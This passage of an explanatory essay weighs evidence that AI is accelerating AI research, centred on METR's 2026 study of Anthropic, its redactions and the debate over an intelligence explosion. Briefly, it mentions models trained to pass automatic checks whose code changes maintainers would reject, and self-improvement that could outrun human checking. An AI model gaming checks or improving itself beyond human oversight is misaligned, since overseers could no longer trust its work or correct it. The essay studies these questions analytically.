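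They fitted eight kinds of curve to the data, including a straight line, which assumes a steady pace, and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a definite date. They then checked how well each curve predicted later results it hadn't been fitted to, mainly those of the following six months. This is a better test than checking which curve fits the known points, because a flexible curve can fit almost any set of points.

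Progress had clearly sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Overall, two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump in scores and then improved about two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

In 2024, companies introduced reasoning models, used more reinforcement learning, and let models compute for longer before answering. People could have produced this acceleration without AI's help by finding a better method. Several continuously accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines, so we can't tell from the data whether progress shifted to a faster steady pace or kept accelerating.

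WeirdML may be the exception because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which isn't what companies have been training for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the researchers might have missed a change. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easy to use because a computer can check the answers. Progress may have sped up less in other kinds of work.

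### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time researchers inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The researchers held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it let the researchers use its models for free. METR published the results on 5 November.

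METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's index may not match Epoch's closely. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that Anthropic's includes more programming and more tasks in which a model has to act on its own, while difficult mathematics drives more of the progress on Epoch's. He thinks Anthropic's is the better one to watch for signs of a feedback loop, because that loop would depend mainly on programming and acting autonomously.

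The confidence interval doesn't include every source of uncertainty. When METR made other reasonable choices in its analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic might tune its models less to such tests than other companies do.

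METR also gave an overall judgment based on interviews and other internal data as well as the index. Most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR presented this as a subjective conclusion, though Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi labels the range a confidence interval. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary, considerable disagreement remained within the team.

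METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and everything else added 0.2. METR called the guess very uncertain and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause.

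Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet on its own make the most important contributions to training a model. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

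METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no evidence of a significant one. But it had little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

These results surprised many close observers of the subject. METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder and progress depends on growing amounts of computing power. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress that year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to thezvi.

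### What the public can't check

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any private information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed material. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment far more than they ideally should.

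McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern if faster progress is dangerous, though secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

A separate METR review, listed under the same date in METR's *Updates*, gives a reason not to rely on companies' public statements alone. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private version gave a central estimate just under 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a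 factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. "Less than 2" was therefore accurate for that indicator, but "about 2" would have been more informative. According to the news story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

### Reasons to doubt the doubling

METR listed several reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. AECI concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers, and models may improve faster on these than on the rest of a researcher's job. In an earlier test, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic checks. If a company trains its models to pass such checks, scores can rise faster than the usefulness of the work.

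Anthropic's earlier pace may also have been unusually slow. Suppose a company normally gains 13 points a year on some index but gained only 10 a year during the period used for comparison. If it now gains 19, it appears to have sped up 1.9 times, but its pace is only about 1.5 times normal.

Higher spending is another possible explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a company can also hire more researchers, run more experiments and buy better data. If these inputs grew faster than before, progress could have sped up without much help from AI. METR took this into account when it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent, but outsiders can't repeat that step because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence.

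The errors could also be in the other direction. Some of the growth rates METR saw had recently risen further, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model is in practice.

Anthropic's staff gave by far the highest estimates. In informal polls, those using the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the same as a gain for the whole company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

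METR (2026) had raised the same problem in the spring, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticized the report's staff survey for its small sample and its coarse, poorly framed questions. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

The 12-fold estimate could have been made honestly and still be consistent with a doubling. If AI made 55 percent of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other 45 percent unchanged, the work overall would go about twice as fast.

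### One doubling or a loop

A company can double its pace once without starting an intelligence explosion. It might even fall back to its old pace, because research gets harder as software improves.

Suppose Anthropic's staff and chips together grow threefold a year, and this used to be just enough to keep progress steady. If the pace of progress doubles, the company uses up the easier ideas twice as fast, so research effort has to grow ninefold a year to maintain the new pace. If staff and chips still provide only a threefold increase, AI has to provide another threefold increase every year.

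The table uses the growth equation to compare the pace of software progress in different cases with the old pace, assuming that *r* is 1.

| How much AI multiplies research effort from now on | Pace now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as it does today | 2× | 1.2× | 1.06× |
| Three times as much each year | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Nine times as much each year | 2× | 2.95× | 3× |
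| In proportion to the software's efficiency | 2× | 6× | 18× |

All four companies look the same today. In the top row, AI gives researchers a large but fixed amount of help, and most of the speed-up is gone within a year. In the bottom row, every improvement in the software increases that help, and the pace triples each year. The pace couldn't keep tripling for long. At 18 times the old pace, software that used to become three times as efficient in a year would become almost 400 million times as efficient in a year, and it would reach some limit before that.

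Even in the bottom row, the pace rises only because the company keeps adding staff and chips while AI helps. If it stopped adding both, software would keep improving at a constant pace. To accelerate without them, the company would need *r* above 1 or AI help that grows faster than the software's efficiency.

METR's results are good evidence that AI now speeds up research at one company, but they don't show that the self-improvement loop can sustain itself. They suggest the loop is stronger than most outsiders had assumed. Naam's calculation that it was 5 to 10 times too weak predates these results.

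### What the next year could show

If Anthropic's pace falls to near its old level by late 2027, that would suggest AI gave the company a one-time boost. A steady pace of 2 would be harder to distinguish from a rise to 3, because METR wouldn't be surprised if the pace were already closer to 3. More models will provide more data, but METR or a similar group would need access again to include the unreleased ones.

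Much of the evidence for continuing acceleration comes from those models. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos was released, and was equally fast before and after. Anthropic finished training three further models between July and October 2026. If it releases them, outside testers can check whether they are as far ahead as the internal scores suggest.

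A rising pace of progress would mean little without figures for staff, chips and spending over the same period. The most useful observation would be progress that keeps accelerating at a company whose staff and chips have stopped growing. That may never happen by itself, since successful companies usually expand, but a company could run a small test by keeping one team's resources fixed for several months while giving it each new model.

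Measuring something other than test scores would also help. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have examined public records of discoveries in mathematics, computer security and algorithms to see whether language models have raised the rate of discovery. If the loop is getting stronger, recorded discoveries should eventually come faster, including in fields where nobody can check a result automatically.

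It would matter even more if AI took over the research from people. While AI remains an assistant, the work left to people limits the pace of everything else. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa had used a simple eight-parameter model to project 99 percent automation in about 2032. By the end of 2027, it should be fairly clear whether Todd's dates were too early.

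These forecasts use the same two methods as the 2008 debate. Someone who simply extended Anthropic's trend from before October 2025 would have missed the acceleration. Yudkowsky got the direction right with his weak inside view that research should speed up when something other than an unaided human brain does part of it. Hanson also expected machines to speed up innovation, so this doesn't favor Yudkowsky over him.

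Yudkowsky also predicted that self-improvement would almost certainly either die out or accelerate too fast for people to follow. He considered it unlikely that the pace would double over a year while people checked the work and made the main decisions. He could fairly answer that an AI that assists human researchers is not yet improving itself in the sense he meant. That answer will get weaker if AI takes over most of the research and people can still keep up. His prediction will look much better if the pace jumps soon after AI takes over the last steps done by people.
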